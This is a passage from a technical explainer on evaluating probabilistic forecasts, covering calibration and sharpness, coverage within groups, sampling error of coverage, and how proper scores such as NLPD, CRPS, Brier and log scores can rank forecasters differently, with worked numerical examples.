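The simulation by Lerch and colleagues showed that two calibrated forecasters can differ in how much they know. A similar pair shows which measures can be used to distinguish them. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a mean, which varies from case to case, and noise, both normal with variance 1. An informed forecaster knows each mean and states the correct noise variance. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2, and issues it every time. (The name comes from weather forecasts based only on historical records.) The last row adds the wide forecaster, who knows each mean but states a variance of 2.

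| Forecaster | Coverage of 95% interval | Width | RMSE | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 95.0% | 3.92 | 1.000 | 1.419 |
| Climatological | 95.0% | 5.54 | 1.414 | 1.766 |
| Wide | 99.4% | 5.54 | 1.000 | 1.516 |

The informed and climatological forecasters are both calibrated, so neither coverage nor a PIT histogram can separate them, but width, RMSE and NLPD can. Width cannot separate the climatological forecaster from the wide one. The climatological forecaster's intervals are wide because it uses little information, while the wide forecaster's intervals are wider than its errors warrant. The climatological forecaster is better calibrated, but the wide forecaster has better RMSE and NLPD.

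Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes of this kind and added two more forecasters. The "unfocused" one issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted randomly up or down by 1. The other comes from an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a lead forecaster randomly assigns each forecast to one of three students. One student's mean is always 0.5 too high, another's is always 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but states a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

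| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width | NLPD | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The PIT histograms of all four forecasters were essentially flat, even though every one of the students' forecasts was wrong. The students' errors nearly cancelled out, so the cumulative distribution of their PIT values was within 0.0032 of the uniform distribution. Width and both scores ranked the four forecasters in the same order.

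Another check compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes. It detects two of the imperfect forecasters, the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's, whose average forecast distributions have variances of 2.5 and 2.4, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. The climatological forecaster passes this check too, because its forecast is the distribution of the outcomes.

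The principle depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that under a strict enough definition, the sharpest calibrated forecasts are the ideal ones. They also show that a flat PIT histogram is not strict enough, by constructing forecasts that have one and are sharper than the ideal forecasts. For a numerical example, suppose that all outcomes have mean 0, but half have a standard deviation of 1 (the harder cases) and half have 0.1 (the easier cases). For the harder cases, a forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. For the easier cases, the forecaster states the same mixture with both standard deviations halved. The resulting PIT histogram is exactly flat. The forecaster's 50% intervals average 0.38 in width, compared with 0.74 for the ideal forecaster, but they contain only 20%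 of the harder outcomes and 80% of the easier ones.

These measures can conflict, as they did when Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. The persistence method starts from the latest observation, the autoregressive method uses the site's recent history, and the regime-switching method also uses observations from two other sites.

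| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 50% interval (m/s) | Width of 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive method comes closest to 90% coverage, but its 50% intervals contain too many outcomes and its PIT histogram is humped. Persistence has narrower 50% intervals than the autoregressive method but wider 90% intervals, so which of the two is narrower depends on the level. The regime-switching method is the sharpest at both levels and has the best CRPS, but its 90% intervals contain slightly too few outcomes, and the principle does not specify how much sharpness would justify that shortfall. Proper scores weigh sharpness against calibration, but not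 all in the same way.

### Coverage within groups

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage in each group of cases, weighted by group size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this to explain why a guarantee of average coverage can leave some groups below the stated level. In principle, 95% intervals could miss every case in a group that makes up 5% of the total and still cover 95% of cases overall.

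In the earlier example, outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the cases (the easy ones) and 2 in the other half (the hard ones). A forecaster who states a standard deviation of 1.458 every time gives a 95% interval of ±2.86. This interval contains nearly all the easy outcomes and 84.7% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 92.3%. Widening it to ±3.29 raises overall coverage to 95%, but coverage of the hard cases is still only 90%. Intervals of ±0.98 for the easy cases and ±3.92 for the hard ones cover 95% of each group and are narrower on average, with a mean width of 4.90 instead of 6.58.

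When the groups are known in advance, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* recommends setting interval width separately for each group, using that group's past errors. This guarantees at least the stated coverage on average in every group if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A group with few past cases may need very wide intervals.

Pernot describes a way to check coverage locally:

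1. Sort the cases by something known when the forecast was made, such as the predicted value or the stated uncertainty.
2. Divide them into groups of about 150 or more, or use overlapping groups if there are few cases.
3. Compute the coverage in each group, with a 95% confidence interval, for the 50%, 75% and 95% prediction intervals.
4. Look for groups that miss the stated level and for trends across the groups.

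Pernot checked the coverage of published 95% intervals for the vibrational energies of 99 molecules. Overall coverage was 92%, which is not significantly different from 95%. But when Pernot sorted the molecules by stated uncertainty, coverage rose from 84% to 100%, which suggests that the small uncertainties were too small and the large ones too large. The trend was much weaker when the molecules were sorted by the chemical property that the method's developers had used to set the intervals. Checking coverage only in groups based on that property can therefore miss a problem.

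Grouping forecasts by time is often useful. In the share-price test, Liu and colleagues found that one method covered 92.0% of days but at one point missed 15 in a row. Their own method covered 93.2% and never missed more than four in a row. NFIDD divides PIT histograms by forecast horizon and by the date the forecast was made. In a simulated outbreak, these histograms show that a simple model predicts too many cases, especially at longer horizons and near the peak.

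Grouping cases by their outcomes does not work in the same way. The climatological forecaster gives the interval ±2.77 every time, so its coverage is zero among outcomes above 2.77 even though it is calibrated. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, use a fairer test for extremes above a threshold t. They check that outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply. For the outcomes that do, they replace the ordinary PIT value with

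[F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

which is the PIT value for the part of the forecast above t. A perfect forecaster passes both checks. For wind speeds in the United Kingdom, all three kinds of model that Wessel and colleagues tried failed for extremes. Penalising this failure during training could improve the forecasts of extremes, but it made overall calibration worse.

### How precise is a coverage estimate?

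With n independent cases and true coverage p, the standard error of measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n). For correct 95% intervals, it is:

| Number of cases | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 |

In a test of 20 cases, correct 95% intervals have a 36% chance of containing every outcome and an 8% chance of missing three or more, which would put measured coverage at 85% or less. Pernot calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing 99% coverage from 95% requires at least 150 cases.

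Checking many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. If a forecaster is calibrated in ten independent groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside its 95% limits. A steady trend across groups is therefore better evidence of a problem than one bad group.

The bars of a PIT histogram vary by chance as well. With 200 outcomes and ten bars, a calibrated forecaster should have about 20 outcomes in each bar, but Pernot's method allows for chance counts from 12 to 29. Calibration error is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because chance gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies add to it in either direction. With 100 outcomes and evenly spaced probabilities, the mean squared gap is about 1/600, so a typical gap is about 4 percentage points.

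These figures assume independent cases, but successive forecasts often succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 hourly forecasts span 50 storms, and all the intervals within a storm either contain their outcomes or miss them. The standard error is then 3.1 points instead of 0.7, because the forecasts amount to only 50 independent cases.

When a method sets its intervals from past errors, their coverage also depends on which errors were sampled. Split conformal prediction guarantees the stated coverage on average over possible samples, but any one sample may produce intervals that are somewhat too wide or too narrow. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the variance of long-run coverage as p(1 − p)/(n + 2), where p is the stated level and n is the number of past cases, provided the cases are independent and no errors are tied. For 95% intervals set from 200 past errors, the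 standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. Testing those intervals on 200 new cases adds sampling error, which raises the standard deviation of the measured coverage to about 2.2 points.

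## Would another proper scoring rule remove the disagreement?

Another proper scoring rule can break a tie or reverse a ranking, but it can't remove the disagreement. All strictly proper scores rank the true distribution best in expectation, but they penalise errors differently, so they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. The best-known alternative to NLPD, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), gives different scores to the wide and narrow forecasters that tie on NLPD. It also ranks the overconfident forecaster above the less accurate one, as RMSE does, while NLPD ranks them the other way round.

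### How CRPS works

For a forecast with cumulative distribution function F and an outcome y,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be no higher than x. The integrand is the squared gap between that probability and what happened. For a single yes-or-no event this squared gap is the Brier score, so CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

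On day 1 of the temperature example, the forecast was normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the outcome was 21 °C. The forecast gave a probability of 0.31 to a temperature of 19 °C or less, which did not occur, so the squared gap at that threshold is 0.095. It gave 0.84 to a temperature of 22 °C or less, which did occur, so the squared gap there is 0.025. Integrating the squared gap over all thresholds gives a CRPS of 0.66 °C, in the units of the outcome.

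An equivalent formula is often easier to use. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own, it would reward a forecaster for putting all the probability on the median. The second term offsets this by subtracting an amount that grows with the forecast's spread. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error.

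CRPS depends on distance from the outcome, so it can distinguish forecasts that have the same density at the outcome. The alternative forecast for day 1 put half its probability around 21 °C and half around 35 °C, and it had the same log penalty as the original. Its CRPS is 3.63 °C, more than five times the original's.

The second formula also gives the expected CRPS of a normal forecast. Suppose the forecast has the right mean and a stated standard deviation of σ, while the outcomes Y are normal with standard deviation 1. Then X − Y has variance 1 + σ² and X − X′ has variance 2σ². The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

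E[CRPS] = √(2(1 + σ²)/π) − σ/√π.

For the less accurate forecaster, the errors and the stated standard deviation are both 1.2 times the ideal forecaster's, so its CRPS is too.

| Forecaster | RMSE | NLPD | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1.419 | 0.564 |
| Narrow | 1 | 1.516 | 0.574 |
| Wide | 1 | 1.516 | 0.584 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 2.226 | 0.610 |
| Less accurate | 1.2 | 1.601 | 0.677 |

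CRPS ranks the narrow forecaster slightly ahead of the wide one. It also gives the wide forecaster the same score, 0.584, as a forecaster who stated a standard deviation of 0.656, even though that forecaster's 95% intervals would contain only 80% of outcomes.

CRPS ranks the bottom two rows in the opposite order from NLPD because it penalizes overconfidence much less. When both forecasters miss by 3, the log penalty is 18.2 nats for the overconfident one and 4.2 for the less accurate one, while their CRPS values are 2.72 and 2.33. The overconfident forecaster scores worse than the less accurate one under NLPD once its stated standard deviation drops below about 0.69, but under CRPS only once it drops below about 0.26.

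### Too wide or too narrow by the same factor

Hailiang Du's *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* compares two normal forecasts of a standard normal outcome. Both have the right mean, but their standard deviations are σ and 1/σ, so for σ > 1 the first is too wide and the second too narrow. Du uses NLPD, CRPS and two other strictly proper scores. For a forecast density f and outcome y, the quadratic score is ∫ f² − 2f(y), and the spherical score is −f(y)/√(∫ f²). With σ = 2, the expected scores are as follows.

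| Score | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPD | 1.737 | 2.226 | Wide |
| Quadratic | −0.216 | −0.149 | Wide |
| Spherical | −0.475 | −0.475 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.656 | 0.610 | Narrow |

Four strictly proper scores therefore rank the same pair of forecasts in three different ways. The spherical tie is exact because, for these forecasts, the expected spherical score depends on σ only through σ/(1 + σ²), which has the same value for σ and 1/σ. Du cautions that the example involves normal distributions and does not show that a given score always favours wide or narrow forecasts.

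Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that CRPS penalizes overstating the scale of any distribution by some factor more than understating it by the same factor. The quadratic and Dawid-Sebastiani scores always have the opposite asymmetry, and the spherical score always has none.

Their proof for CRPS is short. Let d(F, G) be the amount by which the expected CRPS of a forecast F exceeds the lowest possible value when the outcomes follow G. This excess is

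d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

which doesn't change if F and G swap places. Stretching both distributions by a factor σ multiplies the excess by σ. Writing G_σ for G stretched by σ, we get

d(G_σ, G) = d(G, G_σ) = σ · d(G_{1/σ}, G).

Doubling the scale therefore raises CRPS exactly twice as much as halving it. In the table above, the wide forecast's CRPS is 0.092 above the ideal 0.564, and the narrow forecast's is 0.046 above. For the quadratic score, stretching both distributions by a factor of σ divides the excess by σ, so halving the scale raises the score twice as much as doubling it.

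NLPD has no such general rule, because swapping the two distributions changes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Buchweitz and colleagues show that overstating the scale increases NLPD less than understating it for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. Overstating increases it more for the inverse gamma distribution, and both errors increase it equally for the Cauchy distribution.

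Taking reciprocals of the outcomes explains both exceptions, because it leaves differences in NLPD unchanged. The reciprocal of an inverse gamma variable is a gamma variable, and doubling the scale of one halves the scale of the other, so the mistake with the larger penalty for one has the smaller penalty for the other. The reciprocal of a Cauchy variable centred on zero is another Cauchy variable with the inverse scale, so both mistakes must have the same penalty.

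The direction of the asymmetry can also change when the parameter is not a scale. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, forecasting a mean of 20 adds 3.07 nats to the expected log penalty, while forecasting a mean of 5 adds 1.93.

### Rank changes in real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for these asymmetries in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. They ranked the forecasters for each state, date and horizon, then averaged the ranks. These are the positions of six of the ten leading forecasters.

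| Forecaster | Position under NLPD | Position under CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The shifts in rank match the theory. On average, the four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked two places higher under NLPD than under CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. None of the eight moved in the opposite direction. However, the Hub stores forecasts as quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to construct a density for each one before computing NLPD, and that step may explain some of the movement.

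They found the same tendency in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of future retail sales. Among the leading teams, those that forecast wide distributions did relatively better under NLPD, and those that forecast narrow ones did relatively better under CRPS.

Forecasters in both competitions differ in many ways besides spread, so a third test isolates the effect of spread better. It uses 30 climate models' simulations of monthly maximum temperatures in northern summers from 1950 to 2014. At each of 3,055 locations, the researchers shifted the simulated distribution to match the observed mean and compared it with a version whose spread was wrong by the same factor in the other direction. Making distributions too narrow where they had been too wide improved the average CRPS of all 30 models, and making them too wide where they had been too narrow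 improved the average NLPD of all 30.

### What should a forecaster state if conditions may change?

These asymmetries can also give a forecaster a reason to depart from their best estimate. Buchweitz and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows the distribution of past outcomes exactly but suspects that its scale will change. In their example, an increase by any factor is as likely as a decrease by the same factor.

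Suppose past outcomes were standard normal, and future ones will have a standard deviation of either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. If the forecaster must state a single normal distribution with mean 0, the best standard deviation depends on the scoring rule.

| Score | Best standard deviation to state |
|---|---|
| NLPD | 1.46 |
| CRPS | 1.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.86 |

Under NLPD, the best variance to state is the average of the two possible variances, 2.125. A forecaster who instead keeps the past standard deviation of 1 loses 0.186 nats on average. Under CRPS, stating a standard deviation of 1.15 instead of 1 improves the expected score by only about 0.3%.

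Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, and point out that people originally recommended proper scores because they seemed to leave no room for it. The result is consistent with propriety, because an equal mixture of the two possible distributions would have the best expected score under all three rules, but the forecaster in their setting doesn't know enough to state it. Under the quadratic score, the same forecaster should state a narrower distribution, so honesty can't fully explain why a forecaster who expects a change, and therefore no longer believes in the past distribution, would widen the forecast.

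### When must all proper scores agree?

Patton (2017), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which every strictly proper score ranks two forecasters in the same order:

1. One forecaster's information includes everything the other knows.
2. Both use correctly specified models.
3. Neither model contains estimation error.

The better-informed forecaster then does better under every such score, for the reason given earlier for RMSE and NLPD, so the ideal forecaster beats the less accurate one in every column of the first table.

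Patton shows that the ranking can depend on the score if any one of the conditions fails. The uneven and steady weather forecasters break only the first condition. For calibrated normal forecasts, expected squared error depends on the average variance, expected CRPS on the average standard deviation, and expected NLPD on the average log standard deviation. The table gives each forecaster's standard deviations for calm and windy days in brackets.

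| Forecaster | RMSE | CRPS | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven (0.5 and 2) | 1.458 | 0.705 | 1.419 |
| Steady (1.3) | 1.300 | 0.733 | 1.681 |
| Uneven, if windy days were harder (0.5 and 2.2) | 1.595 | 0.762 | 1.467 |

In the original example, CRPS ranks the uneven forecaster higher, as NLPD does. If that forecaster's standard deviation on windy days were 2.2, CRPS would rank the steady forecaster higher, as RMSE does, while NLPD would still rank the uneven one higher.

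Patton also simulated daily returns that resemble those of US stocks, with changing volatility and occasional large losses. One forecaster used a normal distribution, which has the wrong shape, with a variance estimated from the past 100 days. The other used the past 100 returns as the distribution, which can take any shape but contains more estimation error. Over 10,000 simulated days, the normal forecast had the better CRPS, which is strictly proper. The other forecast scored better on a weighted version of CRPS that put enough emphasis on losses and is also strictly proper.

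Real forecasters rarely meet all three conditions, because they simplify, estimate from limited data and draw on different sources. In Patton's example of US inflation, professional forecasters and consumers have different information and only a few decades of quarterly data. The median professional forecast had a slightly lower squared error than the median consumer forecast from 1982 to 2016, but the consumer forecast did better under some asymmetric loss functions that are also consistent for the mean. However, one professional forecaster beat another under every loss function that Patton tried. Patton advises telling forecasters in advance which single score will decide the comparison, so that they can fit their models to it.

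In some special cases, the choice of loss does not affect how forecasters rank. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (Navas, 2026) studies forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as the composition of a budget. For the Fréchet mean, a kind of average that uses distances on a curved surface, all consistent losses in a broad class rank forecasters identically when there are at least three categories. For the ordinary mean, two consistent losses can still rank forecasters differently.

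### Brier and log scores for yes-or-no events

Proper scores can disagree even when a forecast is just one probability. When a forecast gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The log score is −log p or −log(1 − p), respectively. The Brier score is at most 1, while the log score has no upper limit.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%. One forecaster always states 1% and another always states 10%.

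| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (true) | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 |

When the true probability is 5%, a forecast of 1% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 10%, because the Brier score depends on the difference between the stated and true probabilities. Under the log score, the ratio matters more. The 1% forecast understates the probability by a factor of five, so it receives a large penalty on the rare occasions when the event happens.

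Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, compared forecasts of world events under a large family of proper scores. They note that researchers often report that the choice of score makes little difference, but usually after trying only a few popular ones. Their own conclusions varied greatly with the score, and they recommend choosing one that suits the subject of the forecasts. Landsgesell and Knoll cite the paper's Spearman correlation of only 0.15 between the rankings of forecasters under the Brier and log scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Model rankings in ScoringBench changed much less from one score to another, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the forecasts.

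### From CRPS to squared error

The energy score family shows how a gradual change in the scoring rule can change the winner. For an exponent β, the score is

E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β.

The energy score with exponent β is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, and β = 1 gives CRPS. At β = 2 the terms for the forecast's variance cancel, leaving only the squared error of the forecast mean.

Landsgesell and Knoll applied this family to five toy models of the curve sin x at 1,000 points between −3 and 3. Each model predicts a single number at each point, so the second term is zero and the score is the average of |error|^β.

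| Model | Prediction | Average score, β = 0.2 | Average score, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sin x + 0.1 | 0.631 | 0.010 |
| B | sin x, but 2 too high at the 50 middle points | 0.057 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.8 sin x | 0.651 | 0.021 |
| D | sin(x + 0.2) | 0.636 | 0.019 |
| E | 0 everywhere | 0.898 | 0.523 |

Model B is exactly right at 95% of the points and badly wrong at the rest. With β = 0.2, the penalty for an error of 2 is less than twice the penalty for an error of 0.1, so B ranks first by a wide margin. With β = 2, it is 400 times as large, and B drops to fourth behind A, D and C.

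These models provide no uncertainty estimates, so the example concerns only how a score weighs large errors against small ones. Landsgesell and Knoll leave open whether models that predict full distributions would change rank as readily.

### Should the log score always be included?

Du argues that every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts should include the log score. One reason is that the score is local, meaning it ignores the probability assigned to things that didn't happen, and Du finds it hard to see why that probability should matter.

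Scores that lack this property can produce odd results, as Du shows with two-peaked forecasts. For a similar example, suppose the bus journey takes 25 minutes. One forecast has equal peaks at 20 and 30 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and another has peaks of the same shape at 25 and 35 minutes.

| Forecast | Density at 25 minutes | Log penalty | CRPS (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
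| Peaks at 20 and 30 | 0.0000015 | 13.42 | 2.22 |
| Peaks at 25 and 35 | 0.199 | 1.61 | 2.62 |

The forecast that all but ruled out a 25-minute journey has the better CRPS. For any given forecast, CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the median, even if the forecast gave that value almost no probability. Someone who cares about distance could call this result reasonable, because the first forecast puts nearly all its probability about 5 minutes from the outcome, while the second puts half of it about 10 minutes away.

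Another argument for the log score is that its differences are easier to interpret. With logarithms to base 2, a difference of one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcomes twice the density that the other did, as a geometric average. In the main example, the less accurate forecaster leads the overconfident one by 0.625 nats, or 0.90 bits, so it gave the outcomes 1.87 times the density. If two gamblers each bet in proportion to their own forecasts, the growth rates of their wealth would also differ by this amount. On CRPS, the overconfident forecaster leads by 0.067. CRPS has the units of the outcome, but Du argues that such a gap has no comparably direct meaning unless one knows the true distribution.

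Finally, Du argues that differences in the log score don't depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. For instance, wind power is proportional to the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of speed implies a forecast of power, and the log score gives the same difference between two forecasters for either quantity. In Du's example with CRPS, the preferred forecast changes at a speed of 11.5 when the forecasts are scored as speed, but at about 11.9 when they are scored as power. Between those speeds, the preferred forecast depends on which quantity is scored.

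*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007) supports the log score on related grounds. It concludes that the quadratic and spherical scores rank forecasters poorly compared with the log score once the outcome is known. It also finds that in many situations the log score is the least affected when a forecaster's satisfaction is not proportional to the score.

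People who prefer CRPS usually argue first that a score should reflect how far a forecast is from the outcome. Landsgesell and Knoll argue that if the outcome is 10, a prediction of 100 should score worse than a prediction of 11. When a model assigns probabilities to separate bins, the log score depends only on the probability in the bin that contains the outcome, not on how far away the rest lies. Du disputes the general claim that CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome, because the two-peaked forecasts are a counterexample.

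CRPS is also less sensitive than the log score to individual outcomes. A forecast that gives zero density to an outcome that occurs has an infinite log score, however good its other predictions were. Du accepts this as the right penalty for calling something impossible when it isn't, and recommends replacing zeros with small probabilities. Critics answer that these probabilities are often chosen arbitrarily, yet can decide the comparison. The drawback of CRPS is that it can be lenient toward overconfidence. In the standard example, a forecaster who put all the probability on the correct mean, claiming no uncertainty, would have an expected CRPS of 0.798, only 41% worse than the ideal forecaster's.

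The practical argument for CRPS is that it needs only samples. Weather services often run a model many times from slightly different starting points, which produces a set of values and no density. For m independent draws x₁ to xₘ, one can estimate CRPS as

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different draws. With draws of 18, 20 and 23 °C and an outcome of 21 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 2 and the second term is 1.67, so the estimate is 0.33 °C. To calculate the log score, one would first have to turn the three values into a smooth density, and the result would depend on how much one smoothed them.

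Much of the dispute is about whether a score should represent the forecast's eventual use. Buchweitz and colleagues note that proper scores derived from actual decisions are often not local, because the loss from a decision usually depends on how far off it was. Du responds that anyone who can write down that loss should evaluate forecasts with it directly. A general-purpose score is for when nobody can, and Du thinks it should then have a clear meaning of its own.

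Different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Waghmare and Ziegel don't regard this as a defect that a better score could fix, and they see no alternative to choosing a score that suits the application. For example, when forecasts cover both easy and hard cases, CRPS gives more weight to the cases with widely dispersed outcomes. That may suit an electricity company whose costs grow with the size of its errors. A researcher who regards the differences in dispersion as a nuisance could use a rescaled version of CRPS that corrects for them. For flood warnings, one can weight CRPS towards high water levels and keep it proper. But simply multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome would make it improper, because forecasters could gain by exaggerating the probability of the most heavily weighted outcomes.

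## When does a correctly computed NLPD or RMSE still mislead?

A correctly computed NLPD can still depend mostly on a single case, on how the outcomes were rounded, or on how an evaluator turned samples into a density. RMSE needs no density, but a few large errors or one large-scale series can dominate it, and it can favour the wrong forecaster when an evaluator applies it to medians. Differences in either metric can also be due to chance.

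### One confident miss

Suppose the ideal forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts and in one of them mistakenly states a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The error in that case is 1, which is ordinary for this forecaster but equals ten of the stated standard deviations. The log penalty is

log 0.1 + 0.919 + 1²/(2 × 0.1²) = 48.6 nats,

instead of 1.4. This single case raises the average by 0.047 nats, about as much as a 5% increase in RMSE across all 1,000 cases would. RMSE itself doesn't change. If the error had been 3, the penalty would have been 449 nats.

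Kohonen and Suomela came last in one task of the PASCAL challenge because of one bad prediction. They sorted the cases into ten distance classes, then predicted a normal distribution for each case, assuming its class was right. They had classified every validation case correctly, by large margins. In the test, 499 of 500 predictions were good, but they put one case in the wrong class and reported a "Huge NLPD loss" in their slides.

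A forecaster can reduce this penalty by mixing a small amount of a wider distribution into the forecast. Mixing 1% of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 into the narrow forecast above would cut the penalty for the miss from 48.6 to 6.0 nats. When the narrow forecast is right, the mixture raises the NLPD by at most 0.01 nats.

NLPD's severe penalty for badly wrong forecasts is useful when one such forecast can do great harm. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may then be more appropriate than a distance-based score. Like Du, *The problem with the Brier score* defends the severe penalty more generally, arguing that a forecaster can never be completely certain.

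That argument depends on the recorded outcome being correct. Suppose temperatures vary around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and two forecasters both predict a mean of 20 °C on 1,000 days. The first correctly states a standard deviation of 2 °C and the second states 3 °C, so the first has the lower average NLPD, by 0.128 nats. Then someone enters one temperature as 210 instead of 21.0. The NLPD for that day becomes 4,514 nats for the first forecaster and 2,008 for the second, so the second now has the lower average, by 2.4 nats. RMSE rises from 2 to 6.3 °C for both forecasters. Evaluators should therefore check the records behind the largest penalties. They shouldn't delete a valid case just because a forecaster missed it, since that would reward overconfidence.

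Some evaluators limit the penalty instead. In surveys of inflation forecasts, respondents assign probabilities to ranges, and some give zero to a range that later contains the outcome. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) suggests scoring the range that occurred with a small minimum probability, such as 1%. FluSight, a US influenza forecasting competition, cut off the log score at −10 nats. Bracher and colleagues point out that this cutoff makes the score improper.

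Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome has a small probability q. Stating q adds −q log q to the expected penalty. Stating zero adds 10q, but it also frees probability for the other outcomes, which reduces the expected penalty by about q. Stating zero is therefore better when −log q is above 9, or when q is below about 1 in 8,100. With a 1% minimum, the penalty is at most 4.6 nats, and stating zero is better for any outcome less likely than about 2.7%. This matters little if the forecasters don't know how the evaluator will score them.

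### Repeated and rounded values

NLPD assumes that outcomes are continuous, so that no exact value has a positive probability. Rainfall breaks this assumption, because many days have exactly none. Suppose 20% of outcomes are exactly zero. A forecaster can put a spike of weight 0.2 and width ε around zero, where the density is then 0.2/ε. If the average penalty on the non-zero outcomes is 2 nats, then

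NLPD = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × log(ε/0.2).

| Width of spike | Density at zero | NLPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.54 |
| 0.000001 | 200,000 | −0.84 |
| 0.000000000001 | 200,000,000,000 | −3.60 |

Narrowing the spike at zero from a width of 0.001 to 0.000001 improves NLPD by 1.38 nats, and narrowing it further would improve NLPD without limit. Nobody using the forecast would notice the change, and CRPS would change by less than 0.001 in the units of the outcome. The forecaster does know that zeros are common, but how much this knowledge improves NLPD depends on the arbitrary width of the spike.

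Deshpande and colleagues credit both the organisers' chapter, *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, and Kohonen and Suomela with showing that forecasters can improve the log score without limit in this way. Kohonen and Suomela used the method in a task where all the outcomes were whole numbers from 122 to 1,000. They replaced part of each smooth forecast density with peaks on the whole numbers. Each peak was 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide and 1.5 × 10¹⁰ high, so it held a probability of only 0.003. An outcome on a peak received a log penalty of −23.4 nats, whereas the log of the probability would give a penalty of 5.8. They came second in that task and recommended that future challenges use CRPS instead of NLPD or alongside it.

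Evaluators can also keep the log score and apply it to probabilities. If they know that someone rounded the outcomes to steps of size δ, they can use

−log[F(y + δ/2) − F(y − δ/2)],

the log penalty for the whole range of values that round to y. On day 1 of the temperature example, with temperatures in whole degrees, this gives 1.745 nats instead of 1.737. The two are close because the forecast is much wider than the rounding step. A spike gains nothing from being narrower than the step, because a probability can't exceed 1. For rainfall, a forecaster can state a probability for exactly zero and a density for other amounts. A dry day then costs −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, under the forecast above.

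In ScoringBench, Landsgesell and colleagues exclude datasets with only a few distinct outcomes. They also smooth spikes in the forecasts before computing scores that use the density, but not before computing CRPS.

### Units and averages over datasets

Converting outcomes from metres to centimetres adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to every forecaster's NLPD. An NLPD of −1.0 becomes 3.6, so NLPD values can't show whether forecasts of river heights are better than forecasts of temperatures. RMSE also depends on units, and the same conversion multiplies it by 100.

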